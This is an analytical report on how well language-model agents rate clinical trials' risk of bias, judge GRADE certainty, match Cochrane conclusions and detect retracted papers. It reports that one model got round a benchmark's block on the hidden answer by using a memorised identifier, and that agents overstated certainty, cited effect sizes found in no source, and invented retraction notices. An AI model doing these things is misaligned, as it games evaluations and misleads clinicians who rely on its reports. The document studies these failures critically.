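Human reviewers often disagree when they use RoB 2. Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, cite a study in which reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.16 for the overall rating. In another, agreement rose from −0.15, which is worse than chance, to 0.42 for the last 11 trials, after the reviewers began using written guidance on how to apply the tool.

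Reviewers who work together agree more than separate teams do. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had three people rate 50 trials, one from each of 50 published meta-analyses. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.56 among the three raters and 0.36 between their agreed ratings and those of the original review authors.

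Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the rules. Huang and colleagues describe trials in which patients knew their treatment and reported their own symptoms, but the staff collecting the answers didn't know which treatment each patient had received. Some Cochrane reviewers decided that knowing the treatment could not have influenced the measurement because the staff were blinded, while Huang's reviewers decided that it could have because the patients judged the outcome themselves. Even if a model handled every such case consistently, its ratings would still differ from many published ones.

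### How well language models do it

Gandhi and colleagues compared how people and OpenAI's o3 rated the same 50 trials. They gave o3 the full articles, a detailed prompt and web browsing. Its kappa was 0.23 with the panel (95% interval 0.00 to 0.43) and 0.14 with the review authors, compared with 0.36 between the panel and the review authors. o3 was probably worse than another human team, but the intervals overlap and 50 trials are too few to establish by how much.

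The largest test of RoB 2 ratings across several models gave lower figures. Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, tested o3, DeepSeek v3, Grok 3 and Gemini Flash 2.0 on 100 trials with RoB 2 and another 100 with RoB 1. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.13 for RoB 2 and from 0.27 to 0.39 for RoB 1. The researchers cite 0.15 to 0.20 as typical for trained people using RoB 2, so the models scored somewhat below a human baseline that is itself low. The models' ratings were also inconsistent between sessions. When a second researcher repeated the RoB 2 ratings in a new session, kappa between the two sets was 0.34 to 0.52.

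Models tend to be too severe. In Gandhi's study, o3 rated 34% of trials as high risk, compared with 22% for the panel and 12% for the review authors. Across 58 overall ratings in Lai's study, the model raised nine false alarms and missed one problem. *ROBOTO2* (Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 245 trials in children and found that the models often answered "no information" when the article contained the information.

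A model that rates trials harshly can still miss the worst ones. In Nyrhi's RoB 2 sample, o3 identified 55% of the trials that people rated as high risk, and Gemini Flash 2.0 identified only 5%. In Rose's study, GPT-4o rated 12 of the 53 high-risk trials as low risk, but it had seen only the methods sections, while the Cochrane reviewers could use everything available.

In most of these studies, one rating is so common that a program could score well by giving it to every trial, so the percentages need a baseline too. The last column of this table shows what such a program would have scored against the same human ratings.

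| Study | Model | Ratings compared | Model's agreement with people | Always giving the commonest rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | GPT-4o | RoB 1, overall, 75 trials | 51% | 71% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RoB 2, overall, effect of assignment, 20 trials | 65% | 75% |
| Huang and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | RoB 2, overall, effect of adherence, 20 trials | 70% | 100% |
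| Gandhi and colleagues | o3 | RoB 2, overall, 50 trials | 46% | 48% |
| Lai and colleagues | o3-mini-high | RoB 2, five domains, low risk or not, 29 trials | 73% and 76% | 79% |

The models' "70% accuracy" is much less impressive than it sounds, because people rated every trial in the sample as high risk. A program that always answered "high risk" would have matched all of those ratings, though it would be useless because it could never tell a good trial from a bad one. The models did identify some weak trials.

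Of the model's 74 disagreements with Cochrane in Lai's study, 19 came from finding different facts in the article and 55 from judging the same facts differently. The model often depended on particular words. If a report mentioned "centralized randomization" but not "allocation concealment", human reviewers inferred that the sequence was concealed, while the model gave a rating of "some concerns". In Huang's study, Claude noted that a psychologist had generated the sequence with Excel's random-number function, but it answered "no information" when asked whether the sequence was random.

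Models also break the tool's rules. Huang and colleagues asked Claude to answer the signalling questions and give the ratings that followed from them. Its answers matched the human reviewers' 83% of the time, but its ratings did not always follow from its answers. When the researchers applied the published algorithm to those answers, agreement on the overall rating for adherence rose from 70% to 90%. ROBOTO2, the software that Chintalapati and colleagues built, avoids the problem by using ordinary code to apply the algorithm. Either way, using a model saves time, since Claude took 1.9 minutes per trial and the human reviewers took 31.5.

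All four models in Nyrhi's study also failed to retrieve public trial protocols, even after identifying the registration number. The researchers ran the models without extra features, so an agent with working search tools should do better. But substituting the human rating wherever a protocol was missing barely improved overall agreement, which suggests that the models' harsh ratings were the bigger problem.

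A simpler tool, ROBUST-RCT, may help. Published in March 2025, it has six core items and is meant to be easy enough for junior reviewers. In Vidor's feasibility study, three medical students and four models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B) applied it to nine trials, giving 54 ratings each. Agreement among the students before they discussed their answers had a kappa of 0.49. The models' agreement with the students' final ratings ranged from 0.46 to 0.69 on a different measure, Gwet's AC2, which gave about 83% credit for a near miss. The AC2 values are not comparable with the kappas for RoB 2. Vidor and colleagues point out that better agreement need not mean better detection of bias. Because the raters worked from the published articles, a well-written report of a fabricated trial could also pass ROBUST-RCT.

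Training a model for the task also helps. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 2, a small open model, on 4,321 RoB 1 ratings from published reviews. They tested it on 161 ratings from 24 new trials, after clinicians had picked out the relevant passages. The model matched the reference ratings 52% to 60% of the time before this training and 73% to 74% after it. Always answering "low" would have matched 68% of the time. The researchers left selective reporting to people because judging it requires checking protocols and registries.

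Two clinicians then checked the trained model's ratings, which raised agreement to between 82% and 84.5%. Neither changed a correct rating to an incorrect one, but one corrected only 13 of 42 errors and the other 18 of 43, so each left more than half uncorrected. Asking a person to approve an agent's ratings therefore protects against errors less than one might expect.

All of these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and none was released that year. Lai and colleagues finished testing in February 2025 and published the results 19 months later. Gandhi, Nyrhi and Vidor all ran their tests in spring 2025, and the newest study, from November 2026, used a model family from 2024. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes in reading articles, finding protocols and following rules, but disagreements over judgement will be harder to resolve because people have not resolved them either.

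### What an agent would gain

Suppose a newer model applies RoB 2 as well as the best human panel. An agent using it would mark down the trial with the biased nurses, explain which results their expectations could have affected, and have a sound basis for one part of a GRADE rating. That would be a real improvement on an agent that accepts every published result at face value.

The same agent would rate the invented trial as low risk. It would catch a few fabrications by luck, when the fabricator forgot to describe allocation concealment or made the two groups too similar, but a more skilful assessor would not catch many more. A model that looks for particular phrases is especially easy to deceive, because a fabricator can copy them from the guidance.

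Correct ratings can even increase a fake's influence. Sterne and colleagues recommend dividing a meta-analysis by risk of bias and treating the ratings as the main way to tell stronger evidence from weaker. In the earlier example, pooling four honest trials with one fake gave a fixed-effect relative risk of 0.75. Suppose two of the honest trials are rated "some concerns" because their reports do not mention concealment, while the other two and the fake are rated low risk. If the agent bases its conclusion on the low-risk trials, the fake's weight rises from 31% to 47% and the pooled relative risk falls to 0.65 (0.53 to 0.79), which is further from the truth than the 0.75 it would have found without assessing the trials.

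## Can AI agents judge how certain a body of evidence is?

After assessing each trial, an agent still has to decide how far to trust the trials together. Medical reviewers use GRADE for this. GRADE uses risk-of-bias ratings, so a fabricated trial rated as low risk with RoB 2 won't lower the certainty rating for risk of bias.

### How GRADE works

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments, start at low certainty because people who chose a treatment may differ from those who did not. Researchers outside medicine now use the system too. *Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of machine-learning research, started comparisons of rival methods at low certainty, and all of them ended at low or very low.

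Reviewers then lower the certainty rating by one level for a serious problem, or two for a very serious one, under any of the five headings: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. A wide confidence interval or too few participants can count as imprecision, and suspiciously large effects in small trials can be a sign of publication bias.

They can also raise a rating, mainly for observational studies. *Dose‐Dependent Effect of Crocin on Depressive and Anxiety Symptom Scores*, a review of trials of a saffron compound, gives two of the three usual reasons: a strong effect and a clear relationship between dose and response. The third is that any plausible bias would have made the effect look smaller.

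The meanings in this table follow *Systematic review and meta-analysis of specific external Chinese herbal medicines*, a review of treatments for swallowing problems after a stroke. The wording follows the scoring rules that Gumus (2026) used to test AI agents in *EvidenceAgentBench*.

| Rating | What it means | How to word a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely close to the estimate | "reduces infections" |
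| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different | "probably reduces infections" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different | "may reduce infections" |
| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different | "the evidence is very uncertain" |

### From raw results to a rating

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a Cochrane review of cholera vaccines. Two trials compared two doses of the Shanchol vaccine with a placebo and counted cholera cases over two years. One found a relative risk of 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) and the other 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74). A random-effects meta-analysis of the 168,540 participants gave 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81).

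These are randomised trials, so the rating starts at high. If both had sound methods and the question is about people in India and Bangladesh, where the trials took place, there is no reason to lower it for bias or indirectness. The interval excludes 1 and the trials were very large, so imprecision is not a serious problem either. Two trials are too few to test for publication bias.

That leaves inconsistency. Reviewers often measure it with I², the estimated share of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

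I² = (Q − (number of trials − 1)) ÷ Q

Q adds up the trials' squared distances from the fixed-effect pooled result, each multiplied by that trial's weight. Here Q is 19.91, so I² is 18.91 ÷ 19.91, or 95%. Both trials found that the vaccine works, but their estimates of how well it works differ widely. Lowering the certainty rating by one level gives moderate, the rating in the Cochrane review.

Another team could reach a different rating from the same numbers. *Outcomes of Digital Biomarker–Based Interventions*, a protocol for a review of health technology, lowers the certainty rating by one level when I² exceeds 75%. *Optimal dosage and effectiveness of imagery practice on athletes’ mental health* lowers it by two, which would make the vaccine evidence low certainty. *Effects of plyometric training on strength, explosive performance, and agility* treats an I² above 25% as possible inconsistency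 but leaves the decision to the reviewers. An AI system can therefore give a different rating from the published one without having made a mistake.

In the same example, only one trial had five-year results, with a relative risk of 0.20, and the Cochrane reviewers rated that evidence high. With one trial, there are no other results to conflict with it, so finding less evidence can produce a better rating. Human experts also sometimes leave out hedges. The reviewers wrote that the vaccine "reduces" cholera at one, two and five years, although the two-year result was rated moderate, which calls for "probably reduces".

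### How a fabricated trial can raise the rating

This example adds a fabricated trial to the two invented tablet trials from the start, which had 200 and 2,000 participants. The fabricated trial reports 1,500 people in each group, with 120 infections on the tablet and 150 on the dummy tablet. This table applies the cut-offs from the review of imagery practice and assumes no other problems.

| | Two honest trials | With the fabricated trial |
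|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect relative risk | 0.83 (0.65 to 1.07) | 0.82 (0.69 to 0.97) |
| I² | 57% | 16% |
| Imprecision | One level off, because the interval includes 1 | No change |
| Inconsistency | One level off, because I² is above 50% | No change |
| Rating | Low | High |
| Wording | "may reduce infections" | "reduces infections" |

The estimate has hardly changed, but the certainty rating has risen by two levels. The fabricator did this by claiming a large sample and choosing a result of 0.80, which lies between the two genuine results. The interval also excludes 1 in a random-effects analysis. Anyone who compared only the two estimates would conclude that the fabricated study made no difference.

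Several fabricated trials by the same person can also support each other. If three invented trials each report a relative risk of 0.70, their I² is zero, whatever the tablet's true effect.

GRADE offers some protection against a fabricated trial whose result differs from those of genuine trials. In the earlier example, where four genuine trials found no effect and a fabricated one reported 0.40, I² is about 85%, and reviewers would lower the certainty rating by one or two levels. But none of GRADE's five headings covers the possibility that a trial never took place. A fabricator who has read the other trials can avoid the penalty for inconsistency by reporting a similar result.

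### How closely AI ratings match human ones

Attempts to automate GRADE are older than today's language models. In 2015, *The Use of Bayesian Networks to Assess the Quality of Evidence* tested a tool that used probabilities to combine reviewers' answers to set questions into a rating. Two people using the tool agreed substantially with each other, but its ratings agreed only slightly with expert reviewers' standard GRADE ratings.

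*Toward automating GRADE classification* (2025) reports better results for URSE, a partly automated tool that applies an adapted version of GRADE. On 115 Cochrane reviews, its ratings matched the human ones 63.2% of the time (kappa 0.44). It was 97% accurate on the number of participants and 90% on I², but only 73% on risk of bias. The parts of GRADE that depend on reading a number are easier to automate than those that depend on judging a trial's methods.

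Lin, Di and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of language models, using *GUIDE*, a system that helps experts write clinical guidelines. They compared its ratings for 300 sets of results with those in eye-care guidelines from NICE, the body that issues guidance for the health service in England. Each step began with NICE's own materials, so a poor literature search could not affect the ratings.

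| Judgement | GUIDE with a specialist | One GPT-4.1 agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 83% | 70% |
| Final certainty rating | 86% | 69% |

These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement. With the specialist, agreement was 90% for indirectness, 89% for inconsistency and 92% for imprecision, so it was again lowest for risk of bias. The version without the specialist also lacked GUIDE's second agent and its automatic reviewer, which looks for disagreements between the two. The 17-point gap in the final rating therefore cannot be attributed to the specialist alone.

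GUIDE mainly calls on the specialist when its two agents disagree, so it misses errors that both agents make. When the system extracted data from trials, every remaining error was a missing number that had not triggered an alert. Similarly, if both agents accepted a fabricated trial, the specialist would have no reason to look at it.

### Are models sceptical enough of weak evidence?

Polzak and colleagues tested whether models could reach the same conclusion as a review when given the same studies. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. A typical question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when one treatment is compared with another. The model can also answer "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". It receives each study's full text if the licence allows, and the abstract if not.

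The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1 answered 60.4% correctly. Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose.

All 24 models failed on a question about whether testing school pupils and staff daily, instead of sending them home for ten days, changed the number of coronavirus infections. The Cochrane authors judged the effect uncertain because the confidence interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" based on a ratio of 0.96 (0.75 to 1.22). That interval is compatible with a quarter fewer infections or a fifth more, so it does not show that the two policies are equivalent. The model also used the figure for infections with symptoms, when the question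 was about all infections.

Models also tended to repeat the conclusions of the studies they were given. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review's answer, and 41% of the time when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because DeepSeek V3 was also used to decide which studies agreed. Still, it fits the broader pattern of models reporting what studies found without assessing whether the findings are reliable.

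Telling models to be more careful did not stop their accuracy from depending on how certain the evidence was. Polzak and colleagues wrote an "expert-guided" prompt that made a model summarise each study's design and population, grade its evidence, and then answer from the summaries. The five weakest models improved, but several of the strongest got worse, and DeepSeek V3's performance fell by nearly 20%.

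That result does not show that GRADE would fail. The prompt used an older kind of scale, which ranks studies largely by design and puts individual trials with narrow confidence intervals near the top. It did not ask the models to consider GRADE's five reasons for lowering certainty, and the summaries may have left out details from the full articles. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

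### When the agent must find the evidence itself

Two benchmarks from 2026 give the agent only a question and access to the literature. The larger is SciConBench, introduced in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026). It had 9,214 questions by October 2026, each based on a Cochrane review. The main test used 268 questions from reviews published after the original models' training data ended.

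Jung and colleagues break each answer into single facts and use another model to compare them with the review. They calculate three scores:

- precision is the share of the answer's facts that the review supports, multiplied by 1 minus the share that it contradicts;
- recall is the share of the facts in the review authors' conclusions that the answer covers;
- F1 combines the two, as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

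Suppose an answer contains 20 facts, of which the review supports ten and contradicts two. Its precision is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45. If it covers four of the ten facts in the review's conclusions, its recall is 0.40 and its F1 is 0.42.

The best of the original eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, averaged an F1 of 0.337 when Jung and colleagues hid the published review. In a September 2026 update with 185 newer reviews, GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411, while six other recent models scored between 0.299 and 0.324. The review authors' own conclusions scored 0.95 when submitted as answers, so high scores are possible under this method.

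But a low F1 does not mean that most of an answer is false. The review neither supported nor contradicted nearly half of the facts in o3-deep-research's answers, and some of these may have been true. It contradicted 6.3% of the facts. Claude Opus 5.5 covered more of the authors' conclusions than any other model in the update, with a recall of 0.481, but its precision of 0.264 lowered its F1 to 0.312. Longer answers are more likely to include something that the review does not mention.

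Agents still often misjudged how certain the evidence was. Jung and colleagues read 20 agent logs and found failures of synthesis in 18, including effect sizes that appeared in none of the sources and claims of effectiveness based on "very uncertain" evidence. Gemini 3 Pro cited "high-quality evidence" that the DASH diet, which is designed to lower blood pressure, prevents heart disease, but the Cochrane review had rated that evidence low to very low. Other answers described strong evidence as weak.

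EvidenceAgentBench looks at certainty more closely. Gumus wrote 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026 and gave them to four agents built on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The agents searched two medical databases and read abstracts. A judge model awarded points for the direction of the effect, its size, the GRADE rating, the wording, the harms and the citations, and deducted points for faults such as invented sources. Scores run from 0 to 1.

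When the agents could find the published review, their average scores ranged from 0.839 to 0.895, and they failed to give an acceptable GRADE rating in 2% to 4% of runs. This was a lenient test, because the judge accepted ratings one level too high or too low. An agent that always answered "moderate" would have been acceptable on 55 of the 65 questions (85%).

The most frequent fault was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence, which occurred in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent. The wording was too strong in 78% of these answers. Usually the agent gave an acceptable rating but left out the hedge, for example by writing that a treatment "makes little or no difference" when the evidence was of low certainty. The problem affected 48% of runs on low-certainty questions and 10% on high-certainty ones. Even when the agent had read the review, 18% of answers overstated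 its conclusion.

A reader may remember a firm statement and overlook the certainty rating beside it. In one answer, an agent called the evidence high-certainty and said there was little or no difference, then further down rated its certainty as low to very low. The review had found the effect very uncertain, but the answer still passed with a score of 0.75.

The exact figures may change because Gumus drafted the scoring rules alone and physicians are still reviewing them. Nearly half of the overstatements were plain claims of "little or no difference", which the physicians may decide to allow. The rate of wording faults was almost the same with a second judge model. The benchmark did not include the strongest commercial models.

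### Why scores fall when the review is hidden

An agent that can find the Cochrane review can copy its rating and conclusion. Hiding the review tests whether the agent can appraise the evidence itself, as it would have to on a question that no review has answered. In EvidenceAgentBench, the agents found the review in 83% to 87% of runs when it was available, but retrieved only about 4% to 6% of the studies the review cited. High scores with the review available mostly show that an agent can find and report a good summary.

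Both benchmarks block access to the review and limit searches to earlier work. The cutoff is the review's publication date in SciConBench and the date of the reviewers' search, which is earlier, in EvidenceAgentBench. These restrictions are hard to enforce. DeepSeek V4 Pro retrieved one hidden review from a database by using an identifier it had memorised, and Jung and colleagues then fixed this loophole.

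On the 40 questions that EvidenceAgentBench used for this test, scores fell sharply:

| Agent | Review available | Review hidden | Answers submitted with review hidden | Average for submitted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.880 | 0.570 | 39 of 40 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0.869 | 0.434 | 31 of 40 | 0.560 |
| Muse Glimmer | 0.884 | 0.432 | 27 of 40 | 0.640 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.822 | 0.320 | 20 of 40 | 0.621 |

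Part of the fall comes from agents that never answered. They kept rewriting their searches until they reached the 40-message limit, and an unanswered question scored zero or close to it. Gumus doubled the limit for three agents on the 24 questions where any agent had run out of messages. Muse Glimmer and Ornith 1.5 gained about 0.29 each, and Qwen 3.8 gained 0.07, which could be chance. Most of the gap remained even with the higher limit.

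Part of the shortfall also arose because the agents had only abstracts, whereas a Cochrane team reads full articles, writes to authors and pools the numbers. The agents almost never reproduced the pooled estimate. In a sample of 17 failed answers, ten gave a lower certainty rating than the review because the agent had reported the limited evidence it could find. This was reasonable given the missing information, but it lost points. Nobody knows how a human expert would score under the same restrictions.

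SciConBench also suggests that searching adds little when the agent can't copy the answer. GPT-5.1 had an F1 of 0.332 from memory alone and 0.300 when it searched with the review hidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.291 from memory and 0.297 with search. For four open-weight models, the two scores differed by at most 0.022. Agents that appraised the trials well should have gained more from finding them.

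### Is a Cochrane conclusion the right answer?

All of these tests except GUIDE's treat a Cochrane review as correct. This is sensible for most questions, because Cochrane reviewers work carefully and publish an explicit rating, and most reviews contain no retracted trials. But the reviews contaminated by retracted trials in the VITALITY study included Cochrane reviews.

Cochrane reviews can also be incomplete. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Bobrovitz et al., 2025) used an AI system to repeat and update 12 of them. The system found a median of two eligible studies per review that the original authors had probably missed. In the new analyses, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. A benchmark that uses Cochrane reviews as its answer key could therefore penalize an agent for finding those studies and correctly changing its conclusion.

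The tablet example shows how a contaminated answer key would affect scores. Suppose a Cochrane review had pooled the two genuine trials with the fabricated one, rated the evidence high and concluded that the tablet "reduces infections". An agent that accepted the fabricated trial could score 1, but one that recognised it as fake and left it out would rate the evidence low and write "may reduce". Under Gumus's rules, the second agent would lose three of the 11 available points for certainty and wording, and score 0.73. If the judge also rejected its wider confidence interval, it would score 0.55, below the pass mark of 0.6.

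Developers who train or select agents by these scores would therefore favour the second agent. The effect on an average score would be small if few reviews in the benchmark are contaminated. Where journals have retracted a trial, researchers could instead recalculate the meta-analysis without it, as VITALITY did, then rate the certainty again and score agents against the new rating.

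## How much protection does checking for retractions give?

Checking whether a journal has retracted a trial is the simplest of the four procedures, but AI models that rely on memory do it badly. Agents that search can do much better, provided they look in the right place and warn the user. But even a perfect check misses trials that journals retract later. In the VITALITY study, Xu and colleagues identified 847 contaminated reviews, 523 of which came out before journals had retracted any of the trials in them.

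### How a machine can find a retraction

Suppose a journal retracts the invented 200-person tablet trial. It publishes a notice, and it should also mark the article's web page and PDF. Like most journal articles, the trial report has a permanent code called a DOI (digital object identifier). The publisher registers this code with Crossref, a non-profit that keeps a record for each code, and can update the article's record to show the retraction.

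Two databases make retractions easier to find. Retraction Watch, a news site about retractions, has a database that lists them with their reasons, and anyone can now get it through Crossref. PubMed, the main public index of medical research, labels the records of retracted papers. An agent can look up a paper's DOI in both. This is an ordinary database query, so the result doesn't depend on how good the language model is.

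*Reducing the residue of retractions in evidence synthesis* (Bakker, Boughton and colleagues, 2024) reports over 36,000 retractions in the Retraction Watch database and over 13,000 in PubMed, and describes both databases as highly likely to be incomplete. Publishers are also inconsistent about marking retracted articles. In one study the paper cites, only 39% of retracted papers in emergency medicine had a watermark, so an agent that opens the PDF may see no sign of the retraction.

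A match in a database can also mean several things. In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) looked up 219 articles that had received a lot of public attention and appeared in lists of retracted or doubtful work. Of these, 144 had retraction notices, but 26 had a replacement or republished version, 16 had an expression of concern, and 12 had only an update or correction. One journal had reinstated an article after retracting it. An agent therefore has to check what kind of notice it has found. If the journal has replaced a faulty report with a corrected one, the agent should use the new version instead of dropping the trial.

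### Where the lookup fails

The agent also has to connect the text it is reading to the right record. With the tablet trial, this could go wrong in several ways:

- The agent reads a preprint, a version that the authors posted online before a journal published it. The preprint has its own DOI, so looking up that code may not lead to the journal's retraction.
- The researchers reported infections in one paper and deaths in another, and the journal retracted only the first. If the residents never existed, both papers are worthless, but the second has no notice.
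- The retraction notice has its own DOI, and nothing in the agent's data links it to the article.
- The agent has no DOI for the paper and searches by title instead, but the two databases spell the title differently.

Thelwall and colleagues ran into the last two problems when they merged their lists. In some titles the Greek letter β had turned into "i2", and others differed only in hyphens or subscripts. Some duplicates remained in the final set of 56,705 DOIs even after the researchers had cleaned the data to remove them.

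Copies of a paper cause more trouble. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the academic librarian Aaron Tay uploaded a retracted paper to several tools, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's NotebookLM, and asked for a summary. None of these three warned him about the retraction, even when the PDF had "RETRACTED" stamped across its pages. o3 could search the web, but it did not check the paper's status.

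A research tool can also keep an out-of-date copy. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a test with a breast cancer paper that a journal retracted in May 2025. PubMed and the publisher's site both showed clear warnings. SciSpace, a tool for searching and summarising papers, gave what looked like the original PDF, and when the librarians asked its chatbot about a retraction, it answered that the paper did not discuss one. Elicit had the version stamped "RETRACTED" throughout the text, but its summary did not mention the retraction.

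Retractions are hardest to check for when an agent repeats a finding that its model learned in training, because there may be no source to look up. Thelwall and colleagues took 61 claims from retracted articles, such as "Green coffee extract reduces obesity", and asked GPT-4o-mini ten times whether each was true. It answered yes or gave another positive response about two-thirds of the time. Some of these claims may have support from other research, but researchers had shown at least one to be false more than a decade earlier.

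### What models remember about retractions

The same researchers tested whether a model would mention a retraction without being asked about it. They gave GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful articles and asked it to rate the quality of each one 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and 190 of the articles received fairly high scores. Some of the retractions came after the model's training data ended in October 2023, so it could not have known about them. It also wasn't told to consider retractions, although anyone judging a paper's quality should.

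Asking a model directly whether an article has been retracted helps only a little. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models the titles and abstracts of 161 of these articles and asked whether each had been retracted. The models ran offline, so they could not search. This should still have been an easy test of memory, because the articles had received wide publicity and journals had retracted all 161 before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training data ended.

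| Model | Retracted articles it recognised | Retracted articles it called unretracted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 29 (18%) | 82% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 (16%) | 84% |
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 19 (12%) | 88% |

All three models recognised the same 14 of the 161 articles as retracted, whereas random guessing would have produced agreement on fewer than one. But all three missed 125, so combining their answers would not have helped much. The models often explained a wrong answer by writing that the title and abstract did not mention a retraction. They had apparently searched the text they were given, where a retraction would rarely appear.

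False alarms were rare when Thelwall tested the models on 34,070 unretracted articles. Given the full text, the models wrongly called an article retracted in 55 of about 49,000 usable answers, or 0.11%. Nearly as many answers were unusable as usable, because they were missing or in the wrong format. The low rate alone does not show that the models can recognize retracted articles, since a program that always answered "not retracted" would raise no false alarms.

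A model's answer that a paper has not been retracted gives an agent little protection. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 papers have been retracted. At GPT OSS's rate, the model would catch about two and pass the other eight, so the share of retracted papers among those it passed would fall only from 1% to 0.8%. An answer that a paper has been retracted is worth following up, but the agent should not repeat the model's explanation. The models invented journal names, reasons and, in one case, a complete plagiarism notice for a paper that no journal had retracted.

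A model also can't make up for poor memory of retractions by looking for errors that might justify one. When Thelwall asked the same models whether articles contained "clear errors" in their methods, Gemma reported them in at least 97% of the articles in every journal, and GPT OSS in 58% to 95%. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found the alleged error plausible in two.

Chatbots raise more false alarms about retractions when a paper's author is notorious. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 unretracted ones by Joachim Boldt, who has the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list. According to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, the chatbots on average found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only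 about 4.5% of papers by other people named J. Boldt. They seem to have judged papers partly by the author's reputation, which is a reasonable ground for suspicion but doesn't establish whether a journal has retracted a particular paper.

When Metze's team questioned seven of the chatbots again three months later, some answers had changed to hedges such as "worth double-checking". A database returns the same result each time unless somebody updates the record.

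### What happens when tools can search

*Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test of search tools, which covered nine free products between June and September 2025. The team chose 15 retracted articles, ten highly cited and five recently retracted. For each article, they asked every tool for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant papers and a summary of the article, then asked whether the article was retracted, and why. A tool handled an article correctly only if all five answers were right, and calling a retracted paper "controversial" counted as wrong.

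| Tool | Articles handled correctly, of 15 | Articles included in overviews without a warning, of 15 | Ratings that changed when the question was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 | 7% |
| Claude | 7 | 6 | 16% |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 | 3% |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 | 16% |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 | 23% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 | 11% |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 | 9% |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 | 11% |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 | 25% |

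The three tools sold specifically for research came last. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that these tools depend on stored databases that their makers update too rarely, but the study could not establish the cause. The middle column also needs caution, because a tool that left a retracted paper out of its overview may not have found the paper at all.

Two accounts of a smaller test disagree. Gu and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in three. Labenbacher and colleagues, citing the same work, write that more than 70% of prompts produced answers that used retracted studies without acknowledging it.

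Tay's experiments help explain why tools miss retractions. He tested academic search tools and the "deep research" agents on two retracted papers from 2020. The first was a much-discussed paper on mentorship in science. Elicit, AI2 Scholar QA and the deep research agents flagged its retraction, while Scite Assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the paper without a warning. Scopus AI left the paper out of its results.

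The second paper's retraction had attracted one Retraction Watch post and almost no other comment. AI2 Scholar QA, which had done well on the first paper, cited this one as if it were sound. Tay suspects that the tool had learned of the first retraction from articles that discussed it. That method is unreliable because, according to Bakker and colleagues, over 94% of the citations that biomedical papers receive after retraction do not mention the retraction. Undermind failed on the famous first paper but passed on the second, which had "RETRACTED" in its title in Undermind's data.

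OpenAI's and Gemini's deep research agents found both retractions because they searched the open web, where the Retraction Watch post was easy to find. Other tools had the right information but did not report it. Scite's ordinary search labelled the mentorship paper as retracted, but its assistant summarised the paper without mentioning the retraction.

Two papers are too few to rank the tools, all of which now have newer versions. The models of December 2026 are probably better at finding a retraction notice when they look for one. But a better model won't help if the tool supplies an old PDF or removes the retraction label before the model sees the paper. These are design faults, and automatically checking every paper for a retraction would correct many of them.

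### What a perfect check would still miss

Even an agent that matches every paper to the right record and never loses a warning has to wait for journals to issue retractions. In VITALITY, the median time from a trial's publication to its retraction was 21.3 months, and a quarter of the trials took longer than 89.8 months, or about seven and a half years. These figures include only trials that journals eventually retracted, so they understate how long a typical unreliable trial remains in the literature without a notice.

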